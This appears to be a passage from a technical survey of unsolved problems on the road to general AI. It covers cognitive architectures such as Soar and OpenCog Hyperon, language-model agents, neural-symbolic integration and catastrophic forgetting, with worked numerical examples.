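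In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom published the Common Model of Cognition, which describes what the architectures Soar, ACT-R and Sigma share. Perception, motor control, procedural memory (how to act) and declarative memory (facts and experiences) run independently and communicate mainly through working memory. Planning, language and reflection should arise from many simple cycles, without special modules. The three researchers said the model did not yet cover metacognition, emotion, learning across modules, or the difference between remembering facts and remembering events. The model reflects narrower agreement than its name suggests, because Rosenbloom had helped create Soar before he built Sigma, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that researchers on other architectures still disagreed about goals and structure.

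The parts of an architecture can each work and still fail to work together, as with Soar's two ways of improving its decisions. Chunking turns decisions into rules that always give the same answer, so it needs decisions that would come out the same way every time. Reinforcement learning adjusts numerical estimates of future reward, and choices based on those estimates involve chance, so Soar does not chunk them. Laird planned to allow chunking of these choices once an agent had enough experience to make the resulting rule very probably correct.

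Episodic memory, the memory of particular events, has advanced since 2009. The Soar architecture stores what changed between one snapshot and the next. Given a partial description of a past situation, it retrieves the best match, and the agent can then replay what came before or after. A robot can use this to recall where it last saw a tool. Old episodes take longer to retrieve as the store grows, but a more serious limit is that Soar does not generalise from them automatically. After a hundred mornings in an empty kitchen, it would have a hundred snapshots but no stored fact that the kitchen is usually empty in the morning, unless a programmer had written rules to draw that conclusion.

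The same gap appears in other modules. Soar agents learn rules and episodes automatically, but they store general facts only when a rule makes them do so. Soar has no built-in way to learn new visual categories or to predict the effects of its own actions. In 1990 Allen Newell, one of its creators, rated it "yes" on learning from experience. Laird lowered the rating to "partial" in 2022, partly because he applied a stricter standard. He also described Rosie, a Soar agent that has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including their goals and legal moves, from instructions in plain language. Rosie makes little progress without close human guidance and cannot form new abstract concepts by itself. Laird thinks this ability to learn independently is what Soar lacks most.

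Metacognition means reasoning about one's own thinking. Soar does some of this when it reaches an impasse and works on the decision it could not make. But Laird describes a "wall" between an agent's knowledge and the records the architecture keeps about that knowledge. For example, many memories carry a number that reflects how recently and how often the agent has used them, but the agent's rules cannot read it. At best, the agent can estimate how familiar a memory is by timing its retrieval. Researchers have explored metacognition even less in ACT-R.

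Acquiring large amounts of knowledge is now a bigger obstacle than storing it. Soar's memories have held tens of millions of items while the agent still reacted in real time. TacAir-Soar, a 1990s program with more than 8,000 rules, flew all the US tactical air missions for aeroplanes in simulation, but its rules covered only those missions. As of 2022, no Soar agent had a large body of common sense. Laird could not tell whether someone only needed to supply the knowledge or whether Soar's memories and learning mechanisms were inadequate for it.

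Evaluation is weak throughout the field, and developers often evaluate their own designs. A Soar model of a word-association test predicted which problems people found hard, with an R² of 0.98, but a close fit on one test is little evidence of generality. Kotseruba and Tsotsos often couldn't tell whether an ability belonged to an architecture or to a program written for one application. They credited the architecture either way, so their survey probably overstates what the designs themselves can do. For instance, Rosie, an agent built on Soar, can see through a robot's cameras, but Soar itself has no perceptual system for physical sensors.

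### Laird and Wray's second challenge

Besides their challenge about tasks, Laird and Wray posed a second one about designs. One can set it out as an argument:

1. A general agent has to meet all the requirements in a single system.
2. Researchers have built systems that meet some of them.
3. A mechanism that meets one requirement may depend on a choice that makes another harder to meet.
4. Meeting some requirements therefore does not show that researchers can extend the design to meet the rest.

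The argument depends mostly on its third step, and ACT-R provides evidence for that step. ACT-R's small buffers suit the study of human limits, but developers who use it for practical applications often add buffers for each task. This conflicts with the requirement that the system handle new tasks without reprogramming.

The argument shows only that partial success doesn't prove an extension will work. The extension could still succeed, and Soar's history has examples of both outcomes. Its developers added reinforcement learning, two long-term memories and a system for spatial reasoning while keeping the original cycle of operators and impasses. They have struggled with language for much longer, and even Rosie, their best example, cannot process unrestricted language.

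Laird later questioned whether a design fully meets the requirements it seems to meet. He rated Soar on 15 capabilities and gave it eight "yes", five "partial" and two "no" ratings. But he warned that researchers tend to take success on several tasks as proof that a capability will work on every task. He wrote that a harsher judge would lower many of the "yes" ratings to "partial".

Language models with added memory and tools have the unrestricted language and wide general knowledge that Soar lacks. Laird's doubt about breadth applies to them less, because millions of people use them for all sorts of tasks. The second challenge still applies. The added memory is often a searchable store of notes, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, so what the agent learned last week helps only if the search finds the right note and the model uses it well. Developers have met the requirement to store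 experience, but they have not shown that the agent improves steadily as it works.

Defenders of agents built on language models reasonably reply that a language model can use almost any tool described to it in text, so each extension needs much less engineering than a new module in Soar. This makes extensions easier to try, and developers have tried a great many, but being easy to connect does not show that the extensions work together.

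### OpenCog Hyperon

Ben Goertzel, who helped organise the 2009 roadmap, has spent decades developing his own architecture. The latest version, OpenCog Hyperon, centres on the Atomspace, a shared store of knowledge, and MeTTa, a programming language designed to work with it. Different methods of learning and reasoning are meant to read and change the same store, which is one answer to the problem of integration. A Hyperon system should eventually be able to inspect and rewrite parts of its own code.

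In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) believed the design had the breadth and complexity to reach and exceed human-level AGI through a mix of learning by itself and teaching by people. They also argued that simple architectures centred on language models would not achieve general intelligence, because it has many interdependent dimensions.

Hyperon's developers have claimed much more than they have shown. In 2023 the software was unfinished, its roadmap was tentative, and the team described its early demonstrations as potential ones. Its history is another reason for caution. Goertzel recalls that his first systems, in the early 1990s, led to no practical applications, and that he wondered whether they were too small or the approach was wrong. He then built Webmind, the Novamente Cognition Engine and the original OpenCog. Hyperon's developers redesigned the software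 for greater scale, so it could help settle whether size was the problem, but only if they run it on demanding tasks that other people have chosen.

### Language-model agents as architectures

Most people who build AI agents today start with a language model. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) uses Soar as a guide for organising such agents. In its design, the model's input text serves as working memory, external stores hold facts and past events, and a loop proposes actions, selects one and carries it out.

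Similar labels can hide large differences. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared the mechanisms of ten older architectures with eight general frameworks for running agents and 42 more specialised systems. They warn against four false matches in particular:

| Feature of a current agent | Older mechanism it resembles | What the feature lacks by itself |
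|---|---|---|
| A channel that passes messages between components | The global workspace in LIDA | Competition for limited space, with the winning item sent to every process |
| A saved checkpoint | A substate in Soar | A link to a specific kind of failure, and a workspace for resolving it |
| A handoff of work to another agent | An intention in a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent | A lasting commitment, with a rule for when to reconsider it |
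| A guardrail that blocks some actions | The supervising cycle in MIDCA | A diagnosis of what went wrong, and the power to switch methods |

Fan and Lan graded how fully modern systems rebuild each mechanism, from 0 for a mere resemblance to 4 for a mechanism that experience changes. The best modern counterparts reached 4 for six of the ten architectures and 3 for another three. The best counterpart of Hearsay-II, an early design in which specialist programs share a "blackboard", reached only 2. Each grade records the best example found for one mechanism, so the high grades come from many different systems rather than a single agent. One person did the coding, which Fan and Lan call provisional. The grades measure how closely designs correspond, not how well the agents perform.

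The results on integration closely fit the second challenge. Fan and Lan first identified six combinations of mechanisms that seemed to be missing from modern agents, although each mechanism existed somewhere on its own. One combination turned out to exist in a system called GraSP, which chooses among stored skills according to their past success, checks each step, makes limited repairs, and plans again if the repairs fail. The other five still seem to be missing. One of these is Soar's full sequence, in which a particular kind of failure opens a protected workspace and the solution is saved as a reusable rule. Separate agents can classify their errors, rewind to an earlier state, or change their behaviour after a failure, but none in the sample connects these steps as Soar does.

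Progress on other listed problems has been uneven. Several agents now learn from results what to store and retrieve, rather than just logging events. In metacognition, systems such as AFlow use test scores to redesign an agent's procedure between runs, but Fan and Lan found none that could use a diagnosis made during a task to replace the agent's planner immediately. An agent can therefore recognize that its method is failing and still have to continue using it.

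Other researchers keep Soar and use a language model to supply the knowledge it lacks. In *CogRec* (2025), a system that recommends products to users, Soar queries the model when it reaches an impasse. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), language models turn written descriptions into Soar rules. Both approaches could spare programmers much of the hand-coding that went into TacAir-Soar. But chunking guarantees only that a new rule follows from the reasoning behind it, so if the model's answer is wrong, Soar could store the mistake as a rule and apply it without querying the model again.

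### Whether anyone needs to design an architecture

Some researchers think that learned systems make all this design work unnecessary. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, general methods that exploit more computing power had eventually beaten methods that build in human knowledge. A designer who builds in separate memories and a decision cycle may be repeating the mistake of relying on human knowledge. Kotseruba and Tsotsos left deep learning out of their survey in 2016 because its techniques mostly solved practical problems and did not form a unified framework. That reason has weakened, since a single language model can now write programs, hold conversations and interpret images.

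Supporters of designed architectures reply that people still do this design work but call it something else. A language model by itself takes an input and returns an output. Before it can work on a project for a week, someone has to decide what it sees at each step, what it keeps, when it may act and what happens after an error. The frameworks that Fan and Lan examined are meant to handle these decisions.

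A 2023 experiment gives some evidence that both an agent's architecture and its underlying model matter. Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, an agent that plays the video game *Minecraft* by having GPT-4 write short programs and saving the ones that work in a skill library. Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as the earlier agents in the comparison, and its progress levelled off without the library. But the choice of model mattered at least as much. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 writing the programs as it did with GPT-3.5. The experiment covered only one game, and the agent received information about its surroundings as text, so it did not have to interpret images.

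Programmers used to write the rules for what an agent should remember, but some agents now learn those rules from experience. Training might supply the five missing combinations in the same way. Researchers could test whether each combination helps by running the same model with and without it, on the same tasks and with the same computing budget. Fan and Lan propose experiments of this kind, and for each combination they specify a result that would count against it.

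## Unsolved problems in joining neural networks and symbolic reasoning

Neural-symbolic integration aims to combine the learning ability of neural networks with the exact, readable reasoning of symbolic systems. Some hybrid architectures put a network beside a rule system and pass results between them. Many researchers want more, such as a network that starts from a written rule, improves it with data, and returns the improved rule in readable form. In *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017), Besold, d'Avila Garcez and twelve colleagues argued that human-level AI depends on this work and listed what was missing.

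### The case for integration

Besold and colleagues believed that significant progress towards human-level AI would require researchers to reconcile neural networks with symbolic reasoning. They argued that human thought runs on a network of neurons, so anyone who wants human-level AI can't ignore networks. But people also plan, use grammar and do mathematics, and researchers had no workable way to describe such complex tasks formally except with symbols. The artificial networks of the time could not handle the data structures these tasks require.

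The second observation matters more to the argument, but it has not held up well. The 2017 survey already included counterexamples. Networks without built-in rules had described photographs in sentences, completed visual analogies, and learned to communicate well enough to solve logic riddles in teams. The survey also proposed, as a possible "killer application", joining networks that process images to symbolic systems that process text, because large hand-built databases were then the norm for text. Within a few years, networks had become the norm for text too.

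Researchers have shown that neural networks and symbolic systems can, in principle, compute the same things with broadly similar computing resources. But most of these proofs show only that a translation between the two exists, not how to find it. In applications the two approaches still perform very differently, and nobody has fully explained why.

Besold and colleagues named three main challenges: finding the limits of what networks can represent, finding representations that suit both learning and reasoning, and extracting knowledge from very large networks. They added eleven narrower research issues, which fall roughly into four groups:

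- **Learning and reasoning together.** Reconcile the learning of general rules with reasoning from them; learn gradually and from partly labelled data; build agents that learn, reason and act in a cycle; use analogy and inference to likely explanations, with the aim of automating the scientific method.
- **The structure of networks.** Learn how to divide a system into smaller networks; let one network's activity change another's weights, a method called fibring; measure what massive parallelism gains at large scale.
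- **Theory and readability.** Extract rules from networks with thousands of neurons; explain why networks and logic behave so differently in use; develop a proof theory and a type theory for networks.
- **Models of the mind.** Study attention, and compare emotions with the numerical goals that programs usually pursue.

### How the Dagstuhl seminars revised the list

Many of these problems came out of meetings at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre where computer scientists meet for about a week. *Learning paradigms in dynamic environments*, the proceedings of a 2010 seminar, includes an article that lists challenges for integrating "robust learning and expressive reasoning". Seven years later, Besold and colleagues summed up the field's goals in almost the same words.

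According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, the organisers of the 2014 seminar set three topics in advance: how networks can represent and use symbolic knowledge, how to extract knowledge from complex networks, and applications. After the seminar, *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (d'Avila Garcez, Besold and colleagues, 2015) listed three challenges: how systems learn structure, how they generalise symbolic rules, and how to extract knowledge from large networks. Extraction appears on both of these lists and on the 2017 list. This is weak evidence of its importance, because five people co-wrote both the 2015 and 2017 papers, including Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luis Lamb, who had also helped organise the seminar.

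Participants chose the topics more freely in July 2025. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, the 34 attendees wrote topics on sticky notes, voted with dots, and grouped the notes into nine themes, including small data, explainable AI and the field's place in an age of generative AI. This gives organisers less control over the list, but the votes reflect what people wanted to discuss that week, which may not be what they found hardest or most important.

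Another seminar followed in November, with 23 researchers. Thanapalasingam, ten Teije and van Harmelen, in *A Roadmap Towards Practical Applications of Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning*, report four challenges: realistic benchmarks, applications in robotics, healthcare and science, open-source software, and teaching materials. All four concern getting people to use the methods. The working groups now handled the older scientific problems. One group partly lowered the ambition, arguing that "a little logic goes a long way" and recommending benchmarks that need only light domain knowledge.

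Of these problems, the lack of a standard benchmark has gone unsolved the longest. In 2014 the organisers called the lack of systematic evaluation one of the field's most serious drawbacks and planned to define a shared challenge. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Human-Like Neural-Symbolic Computing*, a report on a 2017 seminar, again lists a challenge and an evaluation framework among the expected results. Yet in 2025 researchers still relied on exercises such as MNIST Addition, in which a system learns from pictures of two handwritten digits and is told only their sum. The rules of addition are complete and never change, which is rarely true of the knowledge that hospitals or robot designers work with.

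### Six ways to combine the two

In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted the field's designs into six types that researchers still use. The table gives one example of each.

| How the parts fit together | Example | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols go in and come out, with a network in between | GPT-3 | The network reads text and predicts what comes next. |
| A symbolic program calls a network | AlphaGo | A search program explores sequences of Go moves, while networks suggest moves and judge positions. |
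| A network passes symbols to a symbolic program | Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner | The network identifies objects in a picture, and the program works through a question about them. |
| A symbolic program supplies training examples | Lample and Charton's network for calculus | Software generates problems with solutions, and the network learns to solve new ones alone. |
| Designers build rules into a network or its training | Logic Tensor Networks | Rules become formulas that training tries to make as true as possible. |
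| A network uses a symbolic reasoner while it works | A language model connected to Wolfram Alpha | The model writes a query, and the software computes the answer. |

The last example fits only loosely, because Kautz had in mind a reasoner embedded in the network itself, and Wolfram Alpha is a separate program. The scheme is also so broad that it includes ordinary language models, since words are symbols. Knowing whether a system is "neural-symbolic" in Kautz's sense is therefore little help in deciding whether it needs built-in rules.

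### Variable binding

Suppose a system has a rule about grandparents:

Parent(x, y) and Parent(y, z) → Grandparent(x, z)

The rule works only if y is the same person in both conditions. A symbolic program ensures this by storing one value under the name y. A simple network has only units that are more or less active. If its units for "John", "Jane" and "loves" are all active, the pattern doesn't show who loves whom. The difficulty of keeping those roles apart is called the variable binding problem.

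A designer could give a neural network one unit for every combination of concepts, but representing "x loves y" for every pair among 1,000 people would alone take a million units. People also understand combinations they have never seen, such as a blue banana, and a fixed set of units would have to include these in advance.

Besold and colleagues describe a more compact solution by their co-author Gadi Pinkas and others. Small groups of neurons serve as pointers that can link any two items. The network needs only enough pointers for the current proof, so its working memory grows with n log k for a proof of n steps and a store of k facts and rules. For example, given the rules that a parent's parent is a grandparent and that everyone has a mother who is also a parent, the network can find a grandparent of Anne by settling into a state that encodes a five-step proof that her mother's mother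 is one. But it can also settle into a state that solves nothing, so it isn't guaranteed to find an answer in finite time.

Today's language models handle much of this binding without a mechanism designed for logic. They use attention, which lets a model draw on information from other words as it processes each word. In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that large models mark items that belong together with matching internal vectors. When the researchers swapped the vectors, the models also swapped their answers, for example about which person lived in which city.

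Language models have more trouble with facts stored in their weights than with facts in the prompt. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and it answered 79 percent correctly. When they gave the parent's name and asked for the child, it answered only 33 percent correctly. Models could reverse such facts when the prompt contained them. The linguist Ray Jackendoff had already treated the relation between short-term and long-term binding as a separate part of the problem. These results support him, although they come from older models.

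### Symbol grounding

The symbol CUP is only a label to a program until something connects it with actual cups. Making that connection is the symbol grounding problem. The survey describes one proposed solution, an extended form of "anchoring", in which a robot links its symbols to objects it perceives and repairs the links as it gains experience. The proposal was a research programme, and nobody had yet built the whole system.

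Another difficulty is that a network trained together with a set of rules can produce correct answers from incorrect symbols. For example, a car might follow the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". If its network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the car still stops every time, so training does not correct the mistake. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues called such errors reasoning shortcuts in 2023. This error becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance might not stop for pedestrians.

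People can label some of the symbols directly, for example by marking which pictures contain pedestrians. This often helps, but it takes away some of the benefit of the rules, which developers had hoped to use in place of many of those labels.

### Extracting rules from trained networks

Besold and colleagues report a driving-simulator experiment that suggests what successful rule extraction might look like. Five students each drove through five test scenarios while three instructors graded them. A neural network learned to give similar grades from 43 simulator measurements, such as speed and the positions of other cars. Its designers could write rules into it, including one that left training to find the distance at which a car counts as approaching an intersection. They could also extract what the network had learned as logical rules for an expert to check. Five students are too few to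 show that the rules would suit other drivers.

The task quickly gets harder as the number of inputs grows. A network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million input combinations, and one with 100 has more than 10³⁰. No program can check that many, so some methods run the network on a sample and fit a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to its outputs. A tree that matches the network closely may be too large for anyone to read, while a smaller, readable tree misses cases.

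In 2015 d'Avila Garcez and colleagues listed the amount of computation and the lack of compact descriptions as barriers. In 2017 the target was still networks with thousands of neurons, while current language models have billions of parameters or more. Researchers can now find millions of meaningful features inside such models, such as one that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. This is progress, but a list of features is not a set of rules that would let someone predict what the model will do.

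### First-order reasoning and scale

Propositional logic deals with whole statements, such as "Anna smokes". First-order logic adds variables and the phrases "for all" and "there exists", so one rule can cover everybody. In 1988 John McCarthy complained of the "propositional fixation" of neural networks. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues cited several networks that handled parts of first-order logic in small demonstrations, but attempts to make them useful in practice had failed.

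Most systems avoid variables by making a separate copy of each rule for every combination of individuals. Logicians call this grounding too, but it is unrelated to connecting symbols with perception. The number of copies soon becomes unmanageable. In the survey's example, a network of 1,000 people has a million possible friendships, and the rule that friends of friends are friends needs a billion copies. The rule that everyone has a mother needs infinitely many, because each mother it introduces must also have a mother.

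Markov logic, a method that gives each rule a weight, deals with exceptions but not with this growth. It assigns each possible state of the world x the probability

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ wᵢnᵢ(x)),

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i, nᵢ(x) is the number of its copies that hold in x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The survey gives "smoking causes cancer" a weight of 1.5. If two worlds differ only in that one more copy of this rule holds in the first, that world is e¹·⁵, or about 4.5, times as probable. A smoker without cancer is therefore unlikely but possible. To save work, some algorithms treat indistinguishable people as a group. If nothing separates Anna from Bob, one calculation serves for both, but every fact known about only one of them reduces the saving.

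Computing an exact probability requires summing over all the worlds that satisfy the rules, and n yes-or-no facts allow up to 2ⁿ worlds. Programs can compile the rules into a circuit that shares parts of the calculation. In the usual circuits, the alternatives at each "or" must exclude one another so that no world is counted twice. Thanapalasingam and colleagues report that this condition can make the circuit exponentially large. Participants in the 2025 seminar suggested relaxing the condition, which could give smaller circuits.

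### A rule turned into a training loss

Logic Tensor Networks and similar methods use rules to train a network. Take the rule "every cat is an animal" and a network that gives each photograph two numbers from 0 to 1, a for "cat" and b for "animal". Ordinary logic allows only true and false, so it provides no gradual improvement for training to follow. Fuzzy logic allows values in between. In one version, the truth of "if it is a cat, it is an animal" is

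T = 1 − a + ab.

For a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, T = 1 − 0.9 + 0.54 = 0.64. Developers can add the shortfall, 1 − T = 0.36, to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Training then uses the derivatives, which measure how T responds to a small change in each number:

∂T/∂b = a = 0.9 and ∂T/∂a = b − 1 = −0.4.

Raising the output for "animal" (b) or lowering the output for "cat" (a) makes the rule truer. If one step moves each output by a tenth of the derivative of the rule's truth value (T) with respect to that output, b rises to 0.69, a falls to 0.86, and T rises to about 0.73. If the photograph does show a cat, this step improves the network's answer about animals but worsens its answer about cats.

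Training a network on the rule "every cat is an animal" can lower its score for "cat" more than it raises its score for "animal", especially early in training. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a cat a score of a = 0.5 for "cat" and b = 0.1 for "animal". The derivatives of the rule's truth value, T, are then −0.9 for "cat" and 0.5 for "animal", so training on the rule mainly makes the network less likely to recognise the cat. A network that never recognises any cats satisfies the rule perfectly, because T = 1 whenever a = 0. Labelled photographs counteract this, but developers often add rules because they have few labels.

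Simply forbidding training to lower "cat" would cause the opposite error. If the network mistakes a sofa for a cat but correctly gives "animal" a low value, "cat" is the number that should fall. The rule shows that the two answers conflict, but not which one is wrong. Different fuzzy formulas resolve the conflict differently:

| Fuzzy version of "if cat, then animal" | Truth at a = 0.9, b = 0.6 | Derivative for "animal" | Derivative for "cat" |
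|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach: 1 − a + ab | 0.64 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Łukasiewicz: the smaller of 1 and 1 − a + b | 0.70 | 1 | −1 |
| Gödel: 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |

With Gödel's formula the photograph of the cat causes no trouble, but training would push the network to call the sofa an animal.

Emile van Krieken, Erman Acar and Frank van Harmelen compared a large collection of such formulas in a 2022 article on differentiable fuzzy logic. They found that many, including some of the best known, were highly unsuitable for training, and that there was a strong imbalance between the two sides of an if-then rule. For example, most photographs show neither cats nor other animals, and when a and b are both near 0, almost all of the adjustment from Reichenbach's formula goes to "cat". They proposed new formulas to reduce the imbalance, but the combinations that worked best in their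 experiments broke the usual laws of logic. Designers therefore have to balance logical correctness against ease of training, and nobody has a general rule for doing so.

Using probabilities removes some of the logical oddities. When a = 0.9, a common fuzzy formula for "or" gives "cat or not cat" a truth of only 0.91, while its probability is correctly 1. But if a and b are independent probabilities, the chance that the cat rule holds is again 1 − a + ab, with the same derivatives. Independence is also a poor assumption here, because being a cat and being an animal are clearly correlated. Computing exact probabilities also brings back the heavy computation of summing over many worlds.

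### What systematic reviewers have counted

Brandon Colelough and William Regli published a systematic review of neuro-symbolic AI in 2025. They started with 1,428 papers from 2020 to 2024 and kept 167, all of which were peer-reviewed and had available code. Of these, 63 percent dealt with learning and inference, 44 percent with knowledge representation, 35 percent with logic and reasoning, 28 percent with explainability and trustworthiness, and only 5 percent, or about eight papers, with metacognition. Some papers fell into more than one category.

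The figure for explainability is surprisingly low for a field whose researchers promise readable reasoning. The reviewers counted which topics researchers had worked on, so the figure does not show that explainability is harder than the other topics. They also required available code, which probably excluded much theoretical and commercial research.

In a 2024 structured review in *Semantic Web*, Kyle Hamilton and colleagues asked whether neuro-symbolic systems for language processing had met the field's promises, such as learning from little data and handling unfamiliar cases. Systems that compiled logic into the network met the most goals. But researchers defined "reasoning" so differently that their conclusions were not always consistent, which limits what a count of successes across papers can show.

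### Whether general intelligence needs explicit symbols

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic argument for symbols in 1988. Anyone who can think that John loves Jane can also think that Jane loves John, because both thoughts have the same parts in different places. They argued that a symbolic system guarantees this ability, while a network might learn one thought without the other. Even so, many supporters of symbols want machines to learn most of their knowledge. In an account of his own architecture written with colleagues, Ben Goertzel recalls that as a young man he found the idea of coding all human knowledge by hand absurd.

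The people who make these lists are not a neutral sample. Schloss Dagstuhl announced the November 2025 seminar as a challenge to the belief that scaling alone is enough. The wider AAAI survey also asked researchers how much symbolic AI would be needed for human-level reasoning.

Results in mathematics are the best evidence that neural networks can reason without a symbolic component. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems by combining a symbolic deduction program with a language model, which suggested an extra point or line whenever the program got stuck. In 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing ordinary mathematical prose, without a proof checker. A model therefore does not need an explicit reasoner while solving olympiad problems, although symbolic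 software may have helped to generate or grade its training data. Models have also improved steeply on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI.

Supporters of integration reply that many successful systems already contain a symbolic part. One working group at the November seminar counted AlphaGeometry, and language models with tools and verifiers, as neural-symbolic even if their developers don't call them that. In some robotics systems, a language model writes a plan, a symbolic program checks it, and the model tries again with the errors in its prompt. Participants called this "prompt and pray" because it often works but doesn't guarantee safety.

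OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased neural network, many with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software checks every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said that results without a formal proof could contain errors. The network can evidently propose proofs without Lean, but readers have more reason to trust those that Lean has checked.

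Even then, Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it receives. If someone translates the intended theorem wrongly, a valid proof will establish something else. This is another form of the grounding problem. At the November seminar, Byron Cook of Amazon described the precaution of making several translations and checking whether they mean the same thing. He also proposed measuring reliability in "nines", so that a system with five nines would be sound 99.999 percent of the time.

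Calling these tools symbolic components is fair, but it supports a weaker claim than Besold and colleagues made. They thought researchers would have to reconcile neural and symbolic approaches in both theory and computational models. A model that calls Lean shows only that a network benefits from exact software, as human mathematicians do. If every model that runs code counts as neural-symbolic, hardly any future success could refute the claim that integration is necessary.

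A fairer test would compare the same model with and without a symbolic component, similar to the comparison Fan and Lan propose for agents. The Dagstuhl working group on robotics cited one result of roughly this kind, in which encoded constraints raised a success rate from 20 to 40 percent. The group also found that adding only the constraints a system was likely to violate worked better than imposing all of them.

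## Unsolved problems in learning, memory and generalisation

Developers usually fix a language model's weights before they release it, so anything it later learns from a user stays in its input or in stored notes. Many researchers want systems capable of continual learning, which means learning after release without losing old skills. They also want systems that learn from few examples and cope with situations unlike their training data. Lists from 2018, 2025 and 2026 all include these goals in some form, though they concern very different machines.

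### Three lists from eight years

*The Barbados 2018 List of Open Issues in Continual Learning* (Schaul, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2018) describes 17 issues, with AGI as the stated aim. It draws on part of the discussion at a week-long workshop for reinforcement-learning researchers in Barbados in February 2018. The paper considers an agent that learns from a reward, a number that measures its success, over a single lifetime without resets. The agent sees a tiny part of a vast and changing world, and it cannot undo some of its choices. Most of the issues concern what such an agent should find out, how it should explore, and how it should store and use what it learns.

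Hendrycks and colleagues instead took their ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a theory of human intelligence that psychologists built by analysing which mental abilities tend to go together in test results. Kevin McGrew, one of the paper's 33 authors, helped to develop the theory.

The newest list, from Kriuk's self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), carries much less authority. Kriuk names seven problems that any plausible AGI would have to solve. He concludes that most of them are failures to adapt without human help, and his book sets out to promote adaptation as a field.

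| Problem | Barbados, 2018 | *A Definition of AGI*, 2025 | Kriuk, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without forgetting | Part of "appropriate generalization" | Long-term memory storage, 10% of the score | Own item |
| Learning from few examples | Own item | Small parts of on-the-spot reasoning | Own item |
| Generalising to new situations | Own item | Mostly within on-the-spot reasoning | Own item |
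| Knowing the limits of one's knowledge | Only as a drive to reduce uncertainty | Avoiding hallucinations, 4% | Own item |
| Combining known concepts in new ways | No item | No item | Own item |
| Inferring what people want | Ruled out by assumption | Theory of mind, 2%, comes closest | Own item |
| Exploring and choosing what to learn | Six items | No item | No item |
| Planning with a learned model of the world | Own item | Planning, 1% | No item |
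| Sight, hearing and speed | No item | Three abilities, 30% | No item |

Forgetting has gained the most prominence among these problems. The 2018 list by Schaul and colleagues gave it one sentence under generalisation, but by 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought that memory storage was perhaps the most significant bottleneck. The 2018 list could not have included inferring people's goals, because it assumed a reward that "unambiguously defines success". That assumption suits a video game with a score, but someone who asks an assistant to "tidy up this report" doesn't provide a score.

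The later lists omit exploration, although nobody has solved it. Developers choose the training text for a language model, so people who test such models have less reason to ask how a system gathers its own experience. Researchers who still study agents with a single life continue to include the problem. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) lists ten desirable properties, including control over what the agent senses, learning before any reward makes the knowledge useful, and weighing competing objectives. All three have counterparts in the Barbados list. Five of the nine authors work for one company, FractalBrain, so their list may also reflect what the company wants to build.

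### Forgetting with one weight

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a network trains on something new. It can happen even in a network with a single weight, w. Suppose the network's loss, or error, is (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. Training on A brings w to 1, where the loss on A is zero. Training on B then moves w to −1, which reduces the loss on B to zero but raises the loss on A to 4.

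Training moves a weight in small steps down the slope of the loss. For task B the slope is 2(w + 1), so with a step size of 0.1 each step subtracts 0.2(w + 1) from w. Starting at 1, the weight moves to 0.6, then to 0.28, and eventually settles at −1. The loss on A rises from 0 to 0.16, then to 0.52, and eventually to 4. The rule for these steps contains no term for A, so nothing keeps the weight near 1.

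Designers can add a penalty, k(w − 1)², for moving away from the old value. Training then minimises

(w + 1)² + k(w − 1)²,

and the slope of this sum is zero at w = (k − 1)/(k + 1). A larger k protects task A more strongly:

| k | Final w | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 |

No value of k makes both losses small, because the weight w cannot be near 1 and near −1 at once. Researchers call this conflict the stability-plasticity dilemma. Replay, which mixes stored examples of the old task into training on the new one, has the same limit. Training on equal amounts of A and B brings w to 0, just as setting k = 1 does.

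The best compromise also depends on whether task A will come back. If it never does, forgetting it completely is the right choice. Schaul and colleagues point out that an agent may be unable to tell whether its world has changed for good or will change back.

### What larger networks change

A larger network often has room for both tasks, but ordinary training can still fail to find weights that solve both. If the network gains a second weight, v, that starts at 0 and affects only task B, the loss on B becomes (w + v + 1)². Both tasks have zero loss at w = 1 and v = −2, but training on B alone does not reach that point. The loss on B has the same slope for both weights, so they decrease by equal amounts, from w = 1 and v = 0 to w = 0 and v = −1. Task B then has zero loss, but the loss on A has risen from 0 to 1.

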